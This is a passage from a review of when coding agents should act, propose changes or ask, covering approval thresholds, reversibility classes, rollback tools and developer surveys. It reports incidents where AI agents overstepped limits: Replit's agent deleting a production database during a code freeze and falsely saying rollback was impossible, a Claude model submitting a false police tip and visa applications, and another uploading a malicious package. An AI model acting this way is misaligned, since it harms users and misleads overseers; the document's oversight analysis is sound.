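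The threshold, p*, is the probability at which the two are equal. Solving for it gives:

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The harm is how much worse an unwanted action is than waiting, and the benefit is how much better a wanted action is than waiting. Suppose an unwanted calendar window reduces utility from 1 to 0.4, a harm of 0.6, and a wanted one raises it from 0.8 to 1, a benefit of 0.2. Then p* is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

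A third option is to ask the user, which is usually less annoying than an unwanted action but less convenient than a wanted one. If asking has a utility of 0.95 when the user wants the appointment and 0.9 when they don't, the single threshold of 0.75 becomes two. LookOut should wait if the probability that the user wants the appointment is below 0.40, ask if it is between 0.40 and 0.91, and act if it is above 0.91. Maes also uses two thresholds, but here their values are derived from the utilities.

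The thresholds also change with the situation. An unwanted window disturbs a user more when they are concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A large screen lowers it because the window covers less of the user's work. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because waiting does more harm. LookOut lets users set either the utilities or the thresholds. Horvitz points out that setting a threshold directly still implies a judgement about how bad each kind of mistake is. With a do-it threshold of 0.95, for instance, the user is treating an unwanted action as 19 times as bad as a missed opportunity to help.

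Another of Horvitz's principles is that an uncertain system can do only part of a task, provided it does that part correctly. When LookOut can't determine the day of a meeting, it opens the calendar at the likely week. A coding agent could likewise correct the date check and leave the customer records alone until the developer's intent is clear.

In LookOut, the uncertainty is about whether the user wants any help, whereas a coding agent already has a request and must determine whether a particular change is correct and is what the developer meant. LookOut's question is also closer to a proposal, because the system has already identified an appointment and needs only a yes. A rule for coding agents has to separate proposing a finished change from asking for missing information.

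### The costs of acting, proposing and asking

The following version is a simple illustration, with invented costs in minutes of the developer's time. It uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the agent's change is right.
- L is the cost of an error that nobody catches before the change takes effect.
- d is the cost of redoing a change that the developer rejects.
- r is the cost of reviewing a proposed change.
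- m is the share of errors that the review misses.
- q is the cost of answering a question.

If the agent acts, the only expected cost is that of an error:

cost of acting = (1 − p) × L

If it proposes, the developer always pays for the review. When the change is wrong, the developer either misses the error and pays L, or catches it and pays d:

cost of proposing = r + (1 − p) × (m × L + (1 − m) × d)

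Acting is cheaper than proposing when:

1 − p < r / ((1 − m) × (L − d))

The left side is the chance of an error. On the right, L − d is what the developer saves by catching an error, and 1 − m is the share of errors they catch. Review is worth its cost when errors are common, when the developer catches most of them, and when each catch saves a lot. (The formula assumes that L is larger than d. If a mistake costs less than a rejected change, the agent should never propose.)

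A question costs q, and its benefit is a higher p. After the answer, the agent still has to act or propose:

cost of asking = q + the cheaper of acting and proposing at the new p

With L = 60, d = 10, r = 5, m = 0.2 and q = 3, an uncaught error wastes an hour, and a five-minute review catches four errors in five. The agent should then act when p is above 0.875 and propose when it is below, unless a question would help. Three jobs from the billing program show the difference. They assume that the agent works on a test copy of the database, where an error wastes no more than the hour.

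| Job | Act | Propose | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the leap-year check (p = 0.95) | **3** | 6 | 6 |
| Rewrite how the program rounds amounts (p = 0.8) | 12 | **9** | 12 |
| Repair or delete the invalid records (p = 0.6, or 0.9 after an answer) | 24 | 13 | **9** |

For the first two jobs the developer's wishes are clear, so a question adds three minutes and changes nothing. The rounding code is harder to get right, and only a review can catch a mistake in it. With the records, much of the uncertainty is about what the developer wants. The agent might have a two-in-three chance of guessing the right treatment and a 0.9 chance of then carrying it out correctly, so its overall chance of success is 0.6. If it asks, the developer can tell it which treatment is right, but it could still make a mistake in carrying it out.

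Asking saves a net four minutes in that case, so it would still save time if answering took six minutes instead of three. At p = 0.95, even an answer that made the agent certain would save only three minutes, which is as long as it takes to give. Experiments on clarifying questions can test whether real questions raise p this much.

### What moves the threshold

Changing one or two of the invented numbers moves the threshold a long way.

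| Change to the example | Act rather than propose when p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 0.875 |
| An uncaught error costs 100 hours (L = 6,000) | 0.999 |
| Review takes half an hour (r = 30) | 0.25 |
| Review misses most errors (m = 0.864) | 0.26 |
| Review misses most errors, which cost 100 hours each | 0.994 |
| Review misses most errors but takes six seconds (r = 0.1) | 0.985 |

When an error means 100 hours of lost time, as it might in a live database, an agent that is right 95% of the time should not act alone. The expected loss is 300 minutes if it acts and about 65 if it proposes. Approval still doesn't make the change safe, since 60 of those 65 minutes come from errors that the reviewer misses. If L were brought back to an hour, for example with a backup, the expected loss from acting would be three minutes, far less than with review alone.

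The half-hour case resembles the library upgrade, where the agent edited forty files and the developer read only the test summary. If an uncaught mistake in those files wastes only an hour, skipping the full review is reasonable even if the agent is fairly unreliable. But larger changes tend to contain more errors, and those errors tend to be harder to trace, so p and L usually rise with r.

The value of 0.864 for m comes from an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), in which paid testers approved that share of planted dangerous commands. If the developer is that careless, proposing is nearly worthless and the threshold for acting falls to 0.26. A review that catches fewer than one error in ten would not be worth five minutes at any value of p.

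That conclusion depends on the review taking five minutes, though. Those testers were responding to approval prompts, which people can click through in seconds, and the last row of the table shows that a six-second look can be worthwhile even when it catches little. But at p = 0.8 it saves just over a minute per change, and an interruption may take more of the developer's time than that. When an error wastes 100 hours, even a careless five-minute review is worth the time unless the agent is right more than 99.4% of the time. Poor review is therefore a reason to drop approval where mistakes waste little time, but to improve the review or find another safeguard where they waste a lot.

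The formula also treats m as fixed, but m partly depends on the rule's output. If the agent proposes more changes, the developer has more to read and may check each one less carefully. An approval that looks worthwhile by itself can thus make the other approvals less effective. Automated tests also remove many obvious errors before the developer sees the change, so the errors left for review may be the ones people tend to miss.

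### Where the rule breaks

The agent has to estimate p, and the rule requires those estimates to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the changes the agent rates at 0.95 turn out right. If only 80% do, the agent acts when it should propose. In the example, this wastes three minutes per change, which is tolerable.

The same mistake is far more serious when L is large, because the threshold is then so close to 1 that a team can hardly check whether the agent meets it. To be 95% confident that an agent is right more than 87.5% of the time, a team needs to see 23 comparable changes in a row without an error. For a threshold of 0.999, it needs about 3,000, and a new version of the model may make the old record a poor guide. A team can reasonably use a confidence score to decide whether an agent corrects a date check on its own, but the score is a weak basis for letting the agent rewrite live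 customer records.

L can be just as hard to know. An agent that renames a database column may not know that another department's program reads it. Suppose an error usually loses the team an hour but has a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing it 100 hours. The rare case roughly doubles the average loss, to about 119 minutes, and raises the threshold for acting from 0.875 to 0.94, so an agent that leaves it out will act too often. Using the average is also only right for a team that is indifferent between a certain loss of one hour and a 1% chance of losing 100, and many teams would not be.

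A third difficulty is that a coding agent makes many decisions in a row. If it has a 95% chance of being right at each of 30 steps, every step passes the threshold of 0.875. But if the errors are independent, the whole run has only a 21% chance of being error-free. A wrong assumption at step 4 can also invalidate all the later work that depends on it, so L depends on how far the agent goes before someone notices.

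For this reason, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's model of single decisions does not extend to long tasks. They first watched eight people supervise agents on jobs such as booking travel and processing invoices. When a result was wrong, participants mostly read the history from the beginning, found the first error, corrected it and had the agent redo the steps that followed. Zhou and colleagues built these stages (confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redoing) into a model that spaces check-ins to minimise the total expected time.

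A rough calculation illustrates the trade-off between time spent checking and time spent repeating work. In a hypothetical 30-step task, each step takes one minute and has a 2% chance of going wrong. Each check takes one minute and finds every error, and after an error the agent redoes everything from that step up to the check. Ignoring new errors in the repeated steps, checks and repeated work add about 31 minutes if there is a check after every step, 9 if there is a single check at the end, and 6 if there is a check every ten steps. If the error rate were ten times lower, a single check at the end would add the least time, about 2 minutes compared with 3 for a check every ten steps.

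Zhou and colleagues had 48 people try both intermediate check-ins and a single check at the end. Intermediate check-ins cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The tasks were not specifically about coding, and the paper cites success rates of 30% to 60% for older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. More reliable agents would need fewer check-ins to save time. The calculation also assumes that the agent can redo its work, but a later check can't undo an email the agent has already sent to customers.

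### Hedwig, an agent that learns when to check in

In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) apply a related idea to a working coding agent. They first surveyed 21 engineers, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years and 20 of whom used coding agents at least weekly. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve about losing their own understanding of the code. The rule above doesn't account for this loss of understanding. A developer who understands less of the program will probably take longer to review the next change and miss more of its errors, raising both r and m.

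Hedwig runs from the command line and uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model. A separate program checks each action the model proposes, starting with hard constraints. If the developer has written "never write to files under config/prod/", the program enforces that rule regardless of the model's reasoning. This avoids the calibration problem for actions with a very large or unknown L, because no level of confidence can override the rule.

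If no hard constraint applies, a learned policy scores the action. The policy is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of 13 features of the action into a number between 0 and 1. The features include the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and the language model's confidence. Each decision by the developer adjusts the weights. For example, five approvals on a utility file make later check-ins on that file less likely.

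In Shukla and colleagues' demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Acts, and lists the action only in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Acts, and flags the action for inspection after the run |
| Below 0.20 | Stops for a live check-in |

Hedwig acts in the middle band, where a Maes agent would only make a suggestion. If the score is the chance that the developer would approve, stopping only below 0.20 makes sense when an unwanted action is at most 1.25 times as bad as a check-in. Shukla and colleagues put a needless check-in at about two seconds of the developer's time, and they consider an unreviewed change to a public interface much worse. The hard constraints and a separate approval step for plans catch some of those changes first, and the score may not be a calibrated probability. Still, such a low cut-off seems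 hard to justify by expected loss alone.

The policy also learns what the developer approves, which may not be correct. A developer who approves everything without looking would gradually teach Hedwig to stop asking. Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might limit this effect, but the evaluation doesn't test whether it does.

The language model itself asks most of the questions. In the demonstration, it asks which of two designs a new function should follow before making any edits. Hedwig stores the answer and supplies it to the model in the next session, where the question doesn't come up again. The learned policy and the stored answers handle different kinds of uncertainty, much as proposing and asking do in the rule.

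Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented a cautious developer persona who refuses changes to interfaces, data models and configuration, and a permissive one who approves almost everything. Hedwig learned from 20 synthetic decisions by each persona, replayed three times, while Claude Code received the same preferences as written instructions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations required a check-in.

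| Persona | Check-ins required | Hedwig | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 required | 2, both required |
| Permissive | 0 | 4, all needless | 0 |

For the cautious persona, Hedwig made all the required check-ins (a recall of 1.00), while Claude Code made half of them (0.50). Claude Code missed two changes to function signatures, which define the inputs a function accepts, even though its instructions required approval for them. This is some evidence for enforcing approval outside the language model. Hedwig also made two needless check-ins for the cautious persona and four for the permissive one, which Shukla and colleagues attribute partly to a deliberate minimum level of oversight.

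The difference in recall is two operations in a single run. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, because they appear regardless of the persona. It used synthetic personas, which follow their rules consistently, instead of real developers, who get tired, change their minds and approve things they haven't read.

The learned weights also don't clearly show that the policy learned the intended preferences. In a separate exercise with 15 decisions per persona, the weight on risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious persona and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. According to the paper, a positive shift means that a feature counts more towards automatic approval, so both changes are the opposite of what the personas' preferences imply. Other features may have compensated, or the paper may have described the sign the wrong way round.

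Hedwig's 13 features don't yet include whether a change can be undone. An edit to a working copy and a permanent deletion of data can therefore get the same score if they are otherwise similar, unless the developer has written a hard constraint for the deletion.

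## Reversibility and the cost of a wrong action

Reversibility is how fully, how quickly and how cheaply someone can undo the effects of an action. It largely determines L, the cost of an uncaught error in the decision rule. L includes the harm done before anyone notices the error, the work of restoring the earlier state, and whatever nobody can restore. Four questions help to estimate it:

- **Can anyone restore the earlier state?** This requires a complete record of that state and permission to write it back.
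- **What would that cost?** One command may be enough, or a team may have to rebuild records by hand.
- **How much time is there?** A service may keep deleted files for 30 days and then erase them.
- **Has the effect already reached someone else?** Deleting a message doesn't help if the recipient has read it.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes along similar lines and suggest a policy for each.

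| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can write back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
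| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Act only on explicit authorisation |

The next table applies the four questions and these classes to common coding actions. It assumes that the team uses Git, a program that records successive versions of a repository, called commits.

| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Cost and time | Who else may it have reached? | Likely class |
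|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file whose last version is committed | Yes | One command, at any time | Nobody | R1 |
| Discard uncommitted work | Usually not, since Git may have no copy | Redoing the work | Nobody | R4 |
| Overwrite shared history | Often, from a colleague's copy | Hours of coordination, before old copies disappear | Colleagues who have built on either version | R3 |
| Migrate a schema | Yes for an added column; no for a dropped one without a backup | Minutes to hours | Programs that read the table | R2 to R4 |
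| Delete production rows | Only from a backup or log | Minutes to days, while the backup exists | Customers | R3 or R4 |
| Publish a package | The registry entry, but not the downloaded copies | Seconds to withdraw it | Anyone who has installed it | R4 |
| Send a message | The message, perhaps, but not what people have read | Seconds, if the service allows it | The recipients | R4 |
| Expose a secret, such as a password | No, but a new password makes the old one useless | Minutes, if someone notices before an attacker does | Anyone who has copied it | R4 |

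Even if a published package is withdrawn quickly, other computers may already have installed it. In a security test accidentally left connected to the internet, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public Python registry. According to Android Authority, the package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it.

The classes don't measure severity. Discarding ten minutes of an agent's own uncommitted edits is R4 but does little harm. Charging 5,000 customers twice does far more harm, yet it may be only R2 because the company can refund them.

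### One command, different consequences

An agent types a command that deletes every invoice marked invalid. If its shell is connected to a disposable copy of the billing database, someone can recreate the copy in a minute. If it is connected to the live database, the invoices are gone unless there is a backup. The command is the same in both cases because a connection setting stored elsewhere determines which database it reaches. If an approval prompt shows the command without the database's name, the developer can't tell whether the deletion can be undone.

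The effect of an undo command also depends on the state in which it runs. Waghmare and Sufi tested Git's soft reset command as a way to undo an agent's commit. After an ordinary commit, it restored everything they measured. When the commit completed a pending merge of two branches, it restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge. When a colleague had since added a commit, it removed that commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

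Even a successful restoration can erase later work. In another of their tests, someone edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the agent's saved copy of the whole file erased that edit every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person. These small tests were built to probe particular recovery methods, so they show how undo can fail but not how often.

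### Making permanent actions recoverable

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building undo into the software that runs a language model's actions. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposed code beforehand. But letting the agent act first is reasonable only if the user can undo the result or knows that the damage is limited, a safeguard they call "damage confinement". For example, an email can't be unsent, so a user might let the agent read email but not send it.

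The prototype, GoEX, offers two kinds of undo. In the first, the language model writes a reverse operation for each action, such as deleting a row it has just added. GoEX can test the pair on a small imitation of the database first, but the model may still get the reverse operation wrong. In the second, the database holds the change as an unfinished transaction until the user commits it or rolls it back. This guarantees the undo but slows the system down and can make other users wait. GoEX uses Git in the same way for files. The paper describes a design and doesn't measure how well it works.

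Ordinary software engineering has more such tools. Suppose the developer has told the agent to delete the invalid customer records from the billing database. A team could make that recoverable as follows:

1. The agent writes the deletion script on a branch, a separate line of work in Git, and commits after each step. Every commit is a checkpoint to which it can return.
2. It runs the script in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a copy of the database and no password for the live one. A mistake there can't reach customers.
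3. It does a dry run on the live database, which lists the records the script would delete without deleting them. If the developer expected 40 records and the list has 4,000, something is wrong.
4. The team makes a backup and restores it to a spare database to check that it works. A backup from 2 a.m. can't fully repair a mistake made at 4 p.m., because restoring it would lose 14 hours of other changes. Saving a separate copy of the affected records just before the script runs avoids most of that loss.
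5. The script uses soft deletion, which marks each record as deleted instead of removing it. The billing program ignores marked records, and removing the mark brings a record back. A separate job erases marked records after, say, 30 days.
6. If the program itself has to change, the team uses a staged release, giving the new version to 1% of customers first, then to 10%, then to everyone. The old version stays available in case they need to switch back.
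7. If customers have already received wrong invoices, the company takes a compensating action, such as issuing a refund and a correction. This makes up for the effect without restoring the earlier state.

With these measures in place, the job that runs 30 days later erases the records permanently, rather than the script, so approval matters most before that job runs. By then the developer can also see whether anyone has missed the records, which no one could have known when the agent proposed the deletion.

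### What rollback experiments have measured

Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether agents can use such tools themselves. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets a coding agent choose an earlier checkpoint when it gets stuck. The system then restores the files and the agent's context, the record of the conversation and tool results that the model reads. It also adds a note about what the failed attempt revealed. Zhuang and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks, each with several related requirements.

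| What the agent can do when stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from where it is | 62.2% |
| Rewind files and context, with a note | **87.8%** |
| Rewind without restoring the files | 43.9% |
| Rewind without restoring the context | 65.9% |
| Rewind without the note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files gave a worse result than never rewinding. One likely reason is that the agent then works from a record that no longer matches the files. A product that lets developers rewind a conversation should therefore make clear whether rewinding also restores the files.

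One task shows why later repairs are a poor substitute for a checkpoint. The agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six deliberately malformed test files. Without rewinding, it made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and the task failed. With AgentRewind, it went back to before the program ran and tried again with the right setting.

In the experiment, an automatic checker told agents when a submission failed and described the first unmet requirement, which is more help than they would usually have. AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace, so it can't undo a sent email or the effects of a call to an outside service. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that resumes from a checkpoint may also repeat a request and duplicate an irreversible effect, unless the system has recorded the first one.

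An agent can make the same mistake without rewinding. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer $1,200 for a renewal. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees an error and tries again, and the customer pays twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) introduced faults of this kind into 12 business workflows. The two main models completed 83.5% of the trials that had no fault. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the trials they could complete normally. Agents that simply retried duplicated an effect in 53.3% of all trials with a fault.

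One remedy is an idempotency key, a label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore repeats. On the three workflows whose services supported such keys, agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. Many of the other services ignored the keys, so the average improvement over all 12 workflows was about 11 percentage points and statistically uncertain. The two models were small (3 and 8 billion parameters), and stronger ones may recover more often, but Sah and colleagues also found a gap between normal success and recovery in newer commercial models.

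Other systems plan how to recover before anything goes wrong. *POLAR* (2026) works out a sequence of recovery steps for a proposed action, so that a person can inspect the steps before approving the action. It also describes two earlier systems. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions it has carried out and has a dedicated agent undo them if necessary.

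### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted data from his production database. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

Lemkin had asked the agent to get his approval at every step, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But this requirement was only an instruction to the language model, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

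The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. In posts that LatestLY reproduced, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", while Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quoted a description of Replit's rollback feature that includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and call a deletion harmless because it assumes that a backup exists. An agent's statement about recovery is a prediction, so someone has to test it.

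Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable". According to Fortune, the company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback systems and worked on a mode in which the agent only plans. The separation is probably the most useful of these fixes, because it protects live data even when the agent ignores an instruction.

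### Forms submitted to real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites. In one automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a made-up tip through the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene.

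Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A false tip doesn't destroy data, so a rule about destructive actions can easily fail to cover it. Asking the fourth question about reversibility would have identified the problem, because the form's purpose is to send information to someone else.

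The police learned of Claude's false tip only when Anthropic notified them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By then the site that received the tip had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. The police called the delay unacceptable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests also produced 20 visa applications on a US government website, one in May and 19 in August. The government had processed none of them when they came to light.

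Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact. For the tip and the visa applications, this was partly because a spam filter and a slow process at the receiving end stopped the submissions from going further. Anthropic itself could not stop a form once the model had submitted it. It has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. Turning off access is what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. The cases came from browsing tests, but a coding agent with a browser or a shell can submit the same forms.

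### "Act if reversible, ask if not"

These cases support a simple rule that the agent should act if its action is reversible and ask for approval if it is not. The rule is a good starting point because the developer gets a second chance to catch a reversible mistake. But an agent that follows it literally will ask too often in some situations and not often enough in others.

The rule requires approval too often because some irreversible losses are trivial. An agent shouldn't need approval to discard a temporary file that it made in two seconds. The rule also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes, with some extra protection against data leaks, to recordings of 1,209 harmless runs from two agent benchmarks. Requiring approval from R2 upwards would have stopped the agents 1,904 times. A cruder policy based on whether an action reads or writes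 would have stopped them 1,895 times. The benchmarks mostly cover tasks such as customer service, where few changes are easy to restore. In a Git repository, where most edits are R1, the rule should reduce approvals more, but the study didn't measure that.

The rule also depends on people classifying each action correctly, which they find hard too. Waghmare and Sufi drafted classes for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system suggested, and gave 148 tools a class. Only 75 of these classes matched the draft, and 67 were stricter. Some differences arose because the definitions were unclear, for example about whether to count people who might see a change before the agent undoes it. A team can reduce the risk of misclassification by treating unknown actions as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do, and by calling an action restorable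 only after testing the restoration in the environment where the agent will run.

The rule works less well for harms that develop slowly. Suppose the agent corrects the leap-year check by copying the new code into three files instead of putting it in one shared function. The tests pass, and Git can restore the old version at any time, so the change is R1. A year later, other developers have built on all three copies and altered each one slightly, so restoring the old version would break their work. The change was easy to reverse for a few weeks, but nobody had a reason to do so then. An approval prompt would probably not have helped, because the edit looked fine. A better safeguard is to check regularly for duplicated code, while it is still easy to remove.

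Small mistakes also add up. If an agent makes 400 reversible changes in a month and 2% are wrong, it makes eight mistakes. Fixing each one on the same day might take ten minutes, or 80 minutes in all. If the team finds them months later and each takes five hours to fix, the total is 40 hours. A rule applied to one action at a time would approve all 400 changes in both cases. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a budget for R2 actions, which would partly solve this because a budget can cover a total. For example, an agent might issue up to $200 in refunds a day by itself and have to ask before issuing more. A team could limit unreviewed code in the same way by letting the agent change up to 500 lines before a person has to read them.

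## How much autonomy developers grant, by type of task

The seriousness of a possible error and the chance of undoing it suggest how much an agent should do alone. Developers also care about who is responsible for the result, which parts of the work they enjoy and how much they have to do in a day. In several surveys, developers have said how much autonomy they would give an agent. None of these surveys counted errors, so the level that most developers prefer may not be the one at which the fewest mistakes get through.

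### Before coding agents: bots on GitHub

Ghorbani, Cassee and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste*, studied bots that comment on pull requests or propose changes on GitHub. They interviewed 12 open-source developers in 2020. In 2022 they showed 56 other people pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one version a bot wrote a patch unprompted, and in the other a developer asked for it first. Each person judged two pairs. Of the 112 choices, 62 favoured the bot that waited, 34 favoured the bot that acted unprompted, and 16 were neutral.

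People who used GitHub often were the exception and split evenly. The title's "acquired taste" overstates this result, because comparing frequent and infrequent users doesn't show that anyone's taste changed. The sample was also weak, since 34 of the 56 respondents were students and only ten named a bot they had dealt with. In both scenarios the bot's change was rejected, which may have made the unprompted bot look worse.

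Two of the interviewees said they would feel less joy if a bot accepted their contribution than if a person did, a reason unrelated to mistakes.

### The highest level developers accept

Choudhuri and colleagues covered a much wider range of work in *You Shall Not Pass!*. They emailed 8,000 Microsoft developers and received 1,193 replies. Removing incomplete or careless replies and those from people with no AI experience left 860, and removing those with no usable free-text answers left 448. The first three counts match those in *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey sent in July 2025. The answers therefore almost certainly date from then, a year before *You Shall Not Pass!* appeared.

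Each developer chose two or three of five kinds of work. For each, they wrote where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Choudhuri and colleagues split these texts into 1,535 answers about single tasks and coded each by the highest level of automation the developer would tolerate, on their five-level scale from L1 (no AI) to L5 (full automation). A refusal or a demand for approval capped the level. For example, one developer was happy for AI to take over code review and testing but wanted a mandatory human review afterwards, so the answer counts as L3, where the AI's work takes effect only after sign-off.

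Three language models applied the coding rules separately, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Two researchers re-coded the answers of 67 developers and agreed closely with the models (kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.95 and 0.92). About 8% of the answers fell between two levels and are counted at the lower one in the percentages below.

The median answer was L3, and 74% of answers went no higher. The other 26% gave up required approval, with 10% accepting L4, where the developer has only an optional veto, and 16% accepting L5, where there is no veto. Even if all the in-between answers were counted as L4, about two-thirds would still be at L3 or lower.

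| Kind of work | Median ceiling | Odds ratio against development (95% interval) | Work in which developers accepted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk | L3 | 1.67 (1.18 to 2.38) | Writing tests |
| Development | L3 | 1 (baseline) | Small refactorings |
| Infrastructure and operations | L3 | 0.79 (not significant) | Setting up build pipelines |
| Design and planning | L2 | 0.42 (0.31 to 0.57) | Turning requirements into user stories |
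| Meta-work, such as mentoring and communication | L2 | 0.33 (0.24 to 0.46) | Writing documentation from pull requests |

An odds ratio compares the odds of accepting a higher level rather than a lower one. If a developer has a 30% chance of accepting a level above L3 for a development task, these ratios imply about a 42% chance for quality and risk work, 15% for design and planning, and 12% for meta-work.

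Developers' reasons for granting or withholding autonomy varied with the kind of work. In quality and risk, they would let AI generate tests and run security scans with little oversight, but they wanted to keep code review and the choice of which tests to run. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that developers feel they lose less by handing over testing because checking is already part of the work. In design, one developer feared that a misunderstanding "can derail entire projects", a concern about how hard the mistake would be to reverse. Many developers kept AI out of mentoring altogether because they saw mentoring as a relationship between people, an objection that more accurate AI would not resolve.

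### Accountability, identity and demand

The developers also rated each task's value, how much they identified with and enjoyed it, how accountable they felt for its outcome, and how much mental effort it demanded. Choudhuri and colleagues modelled these ratings separately for the action boundary, where AI starts producing the work, and the decision-making boundary, where approval becomes optional. The table shows how the odds of crossing each boundary change when a rating rises by one standard deviation, with statistically significant results in bold.

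| Rating | Action boundary (L2 to L3) | Decision-making boundary (L3 to L4) |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | **0.82** | 0.91 |
| Identity | 0.89 | **0.78** |
| Demand | 0.97 | **1.20** |
| Value | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Choudhuri and colleagues explain the effect of accountability at the action boundary by what the developer has to vouch for. If an agent writes a migration, a developer who must answer to customers for wrong invoices has to vouch for a script they didn't write. If the agent only makes a suggestion, the developer still writes the script. One respondent said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it".

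Identity affects whether developers let an agent act without approval, because people can give up the typing and still feel that the work is theirs if they make the judgements. A developer who takes pride in the billing program's date logic may let an agent draft a new version but not let it choose which version to use. Demand has the opposite effect, because approving work takes effort and a developer with too much to do has a reason to give up the approval as well as the task.

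That last effect could be harmful, because mentally demanding tasks may also be the ones that agents most often get wrong. Overloaded developers would then stop checking where checks catch the most errors. Choudhuri and colleagues would hand over repetitive toil but protect hard work that builds judgement, a related distinction that managers can't make if they measure only the volume of work.

The effects are small. If a developer has a 26% chance of giving up required approval, a one-standard-deviation rise in identity lowers it to about 22%, and the same rise in demand raises it to about 30%. The difference between the two boundaries is also less clear than it looks from the bold figures. For accountability, the 95% interval runs from 0.70 to 0.98 at the first boundary and from 0.76 to 1.09 at the second. These intervals overlap so much that accountability may well matter about equally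 at both. The evidence of a difference is stronger for demand, which had almost no effect at the first boundary.

*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the same July 2025 survey, reports that feeling accountable made developers more open to AI support and more likely to use it. Developers who will be blamed for a fault have good reason to want a second opinion, but also to write the final version themselves.

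*To Copilot and Beyond* also found that developers limited AI's role even in tasks they thought it could plausibly handle. It concludes that better models alone are unlikely to change those limits. *You Shall Not Pass!*, which shares several authors, allows that the next model may change them. A survey taken at one time can't show which is right. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, developers with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years of building software made no clear difference.

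### What developers grant to the agents they use

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about what they already do, for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). They recruited 124 through referrals and social media, mostly LinkedIn, and 79 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. About 43% answered as industry developers or interns and 33% as freelance or independent developers. Half used agents every day.

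Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate agents' autonomy in each of 11 activities from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work), and counted 4 and 5 as high autonomy. For testing, 53% of respondents chose high autonomy, compared with 51% for documentation, 39% for security and compliance, and 34% for planning. The researchers used this simpler scale after participants in a pilot found the five user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which run from operator to observer, slow and difficult to interpret.

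Individual answers covered the whole scale for every activity. Even for testing, 12% kept the agent under close supervision, and 13% let it plan independently. To compare the influence of the person with that of the activity, Wu and colleagues split the variation in the ratings into three parts:

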